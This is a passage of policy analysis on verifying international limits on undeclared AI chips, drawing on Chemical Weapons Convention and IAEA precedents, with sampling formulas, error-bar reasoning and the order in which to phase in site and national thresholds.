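The Convention's industry thresholds count tonnes a year because factories make chemicals and other factories use them up. Chips can run for years without being used up, so a tolerance for undeclared chips should depend on how much training computation they could finish before inspectors find them. Running 16,000 chips for a year provides as much computation as running 64,000 for three months. If inspectors could be sure of finding any large cache within three months, governments could therefore accept four times as many undeclared chips as they could with a one-year search. The IAEA sets goals for how quickly its inspections should detect a diversion and how likely they are to do so, and a chip agreement would need both.

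Durable goods such as chips are in some ways easier to track than chemicals. After a plant turns 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol into something else, inspectors have to trust records of the conversion. A chip is not consumed in use, and a serial number can identify it until officials certify its destruction. The accounts would have no consumption entries for a cheat to falsify.

Hidden chips also wear out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, a stock of 16,000 would shrink to about 8,200 after three years. Better training methods could easily outweigh the loss. If training became three times as efficient each year, the remaining 8,200 chips could do as much as about 220,000 chips could have done at the start.

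The Convention limits both a country's stock of Schedule 1 chemicals and its yearly additions, and the same pair of limits would suit chips well. Alongside the ceiling of 16,000, the illustrative agreement could limit newly untraced chips to 2,000 a year. Older chips may be untraced because no one kept records when they were sold, but a chip that left the factory last year should have a serial number, a buyer and an address. A rise from 3,000 to 9,000 untraced chips in a year would be much more worrying than a stock that held steady at 15,000.

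### Testing a total with error bars

A government can check its compliance with the one-tonne ceiling largely by adding up what its facilities hold, but it can't count unregistered chips this way. The 15,000 in the example is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in those numbers make a large error in the result. If the sales records are accurate to within 1 per cent of the million chips in the country, the true figure could be from 5,000 to 25,000, and the country could not show that it was within the ceiling of 16,000. With an error of 0.1 per cent, the range would be 14,000 to 16,000, and it could.

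Sales records could be unusually good evidence of undeclared chips. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Even secret government programmes have probably bought chips through suppliers whose records investigators could trace. An importing country cannot alter a foreign seller's books, and comparing its records with the seller's would work better than it does for chemicals, where hundreds of small companies trade the same solvents.

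The comparison is weakest for the countries that matter most, China and the United States. China has its own growing chip industry, so its government could influence both the production figures and the register. The United States has authority over NVIDIA. An outside estimate for either country would rest partly on records from the country under suspicion. Monitoring inside chip factories, which the MIRI draft proposes, would help with future chips but not with those already sold.

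Inspectors could test the register itself quite cheaply. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips that they would have to check at random for a given chance of finding at least one violation:

chips to check = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

If 16,000 of the 985,000 registered chips in the example had secretly moved elsewhere, checking 141 random serial numbers would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. In a much larger case, where 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion would be enough for a violation, Baker estimates that about 580,000 checks a year would be needed. Sampling can only show that registered chips are missing, so it can't find chips that never entered the register, which are the ones the national ceiling is meant to limit.

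Governments would depend heavily on intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites in four countries. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while inspectors in Iraq had special powers after the Gulf War. Agencies' estimates of undeclared chips would have wide ranges, and the agencies would be reluctant to reveal how they made them.

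One response is to write the uncertainty into the rule. In the illustrative table below, a country has a ceiling of 16,000, and other governments' estimate could be wrong by 10,000 either way.

| Central estimate | Range | What other governments may do |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 to 25,000 | Ask routine questions about the records |
| 24,000 | 14,000 to 34,000 | Demand an explanation and extra inspections |
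| 40,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 | Presume a breach until the country accounts for the chips |

Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of data centres and partial penalties. Such a ladder would spare honest governments from an automatic accusation. It would also let a cheating government hide more than the ceiling suggests. Because other governments presume a breach only when the whole range is above the ceiling, an estimate of up to 26,000 would escape, and if that estimate were 10,000 too low, the true number would be 36,000:

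largest gap that escapes a presumption of breach = ceiling + 2 × error

Improving the count would do more good than arguing over the ceiling. With an error of 10,000 chips, as many as 20,000 could escape detection even under a ceiling of zero. To keep that number to 16,000 or fewer, governments would have to reduce the error below 8,000, and with a ceiling of 14,000 they would have to reduce it to 1,000 or less.

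The ceiling also has to account for a government that hides some chips and secretly uses others in declared data centres for banned work, keeping each violation below its limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each part. Halving would split a total tolerance of 16,000 chips into 8,000 undeclared chips and the equivalent of 8,000 declared chips in unaccounted use. Baker likewise warns in an earlier paper that the margins of error in separate checks add up.

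### Which level should come first?

Governments can enforce the site threshold by putting a duty on a named owner and having an inspector count the servers in a room, without knowing how many chips the country has. Scher and colleagues expect the large majority of chips to be in relatively few facilities, so registering the biggest sites first would cover most of the computing power long before it covered most sites. They point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries would have struggled to detect them. On that view, an agreement should start with what its members can check.

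The national total tracks the danger more closely than a site threshold does, as Scher and colleagues' argument about unmonitored chips implies. A site threshold also can't be justified by itself, because whether 16 is too high depends on how many small groups there are and how well they could work together. A limit of 16 is probably reasonable in a country with 50 such groups, but in one with 50,000 it leaves room for a very large hidden project.

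A threshold for each owner would fall between the Convention's two levels. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips under one controller as a single large cluster, even if they are spread over many places. Under this rule, a ministry with 9,000 chips in 600 warehouses would have to declare them all. This would work well against companies, whose accounts and contracts show what they own. But a government that wanted to cheat could put the warehouses in the names of 600 front companies.

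The evidence favours putting the site threshold into force first and using the national total to decide how strict that threshold should be. This sequence is inferred from the points above, and none of the sources proposes it. In the first year, the total would be so uncertain that enforcing a binding ceiling would lead to false accusations against honest governments and fail to catch dishonest ones. Each newly registered site would account for some of the unexplained chips and reduce the error. Governments should still collect sales records from the first day, because companies lose old records and a state planning to cheat would use the delay to hide chips.

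Nuclear inspections grew in roughly this order. Baker notes that they covered only research reactors at first and later every nuclear facility in a country. States that accepted the stronger rules of the Additional Protocol also agreed to report some quantities of nuclear material previously too small to declare. In return, once the IAEA concludes that such a state has no undeclared facilities, it relaxes its inspections of the declared ones. A chip agreement could also offer relaxed inspections to a country whose unexplained total kept falling.
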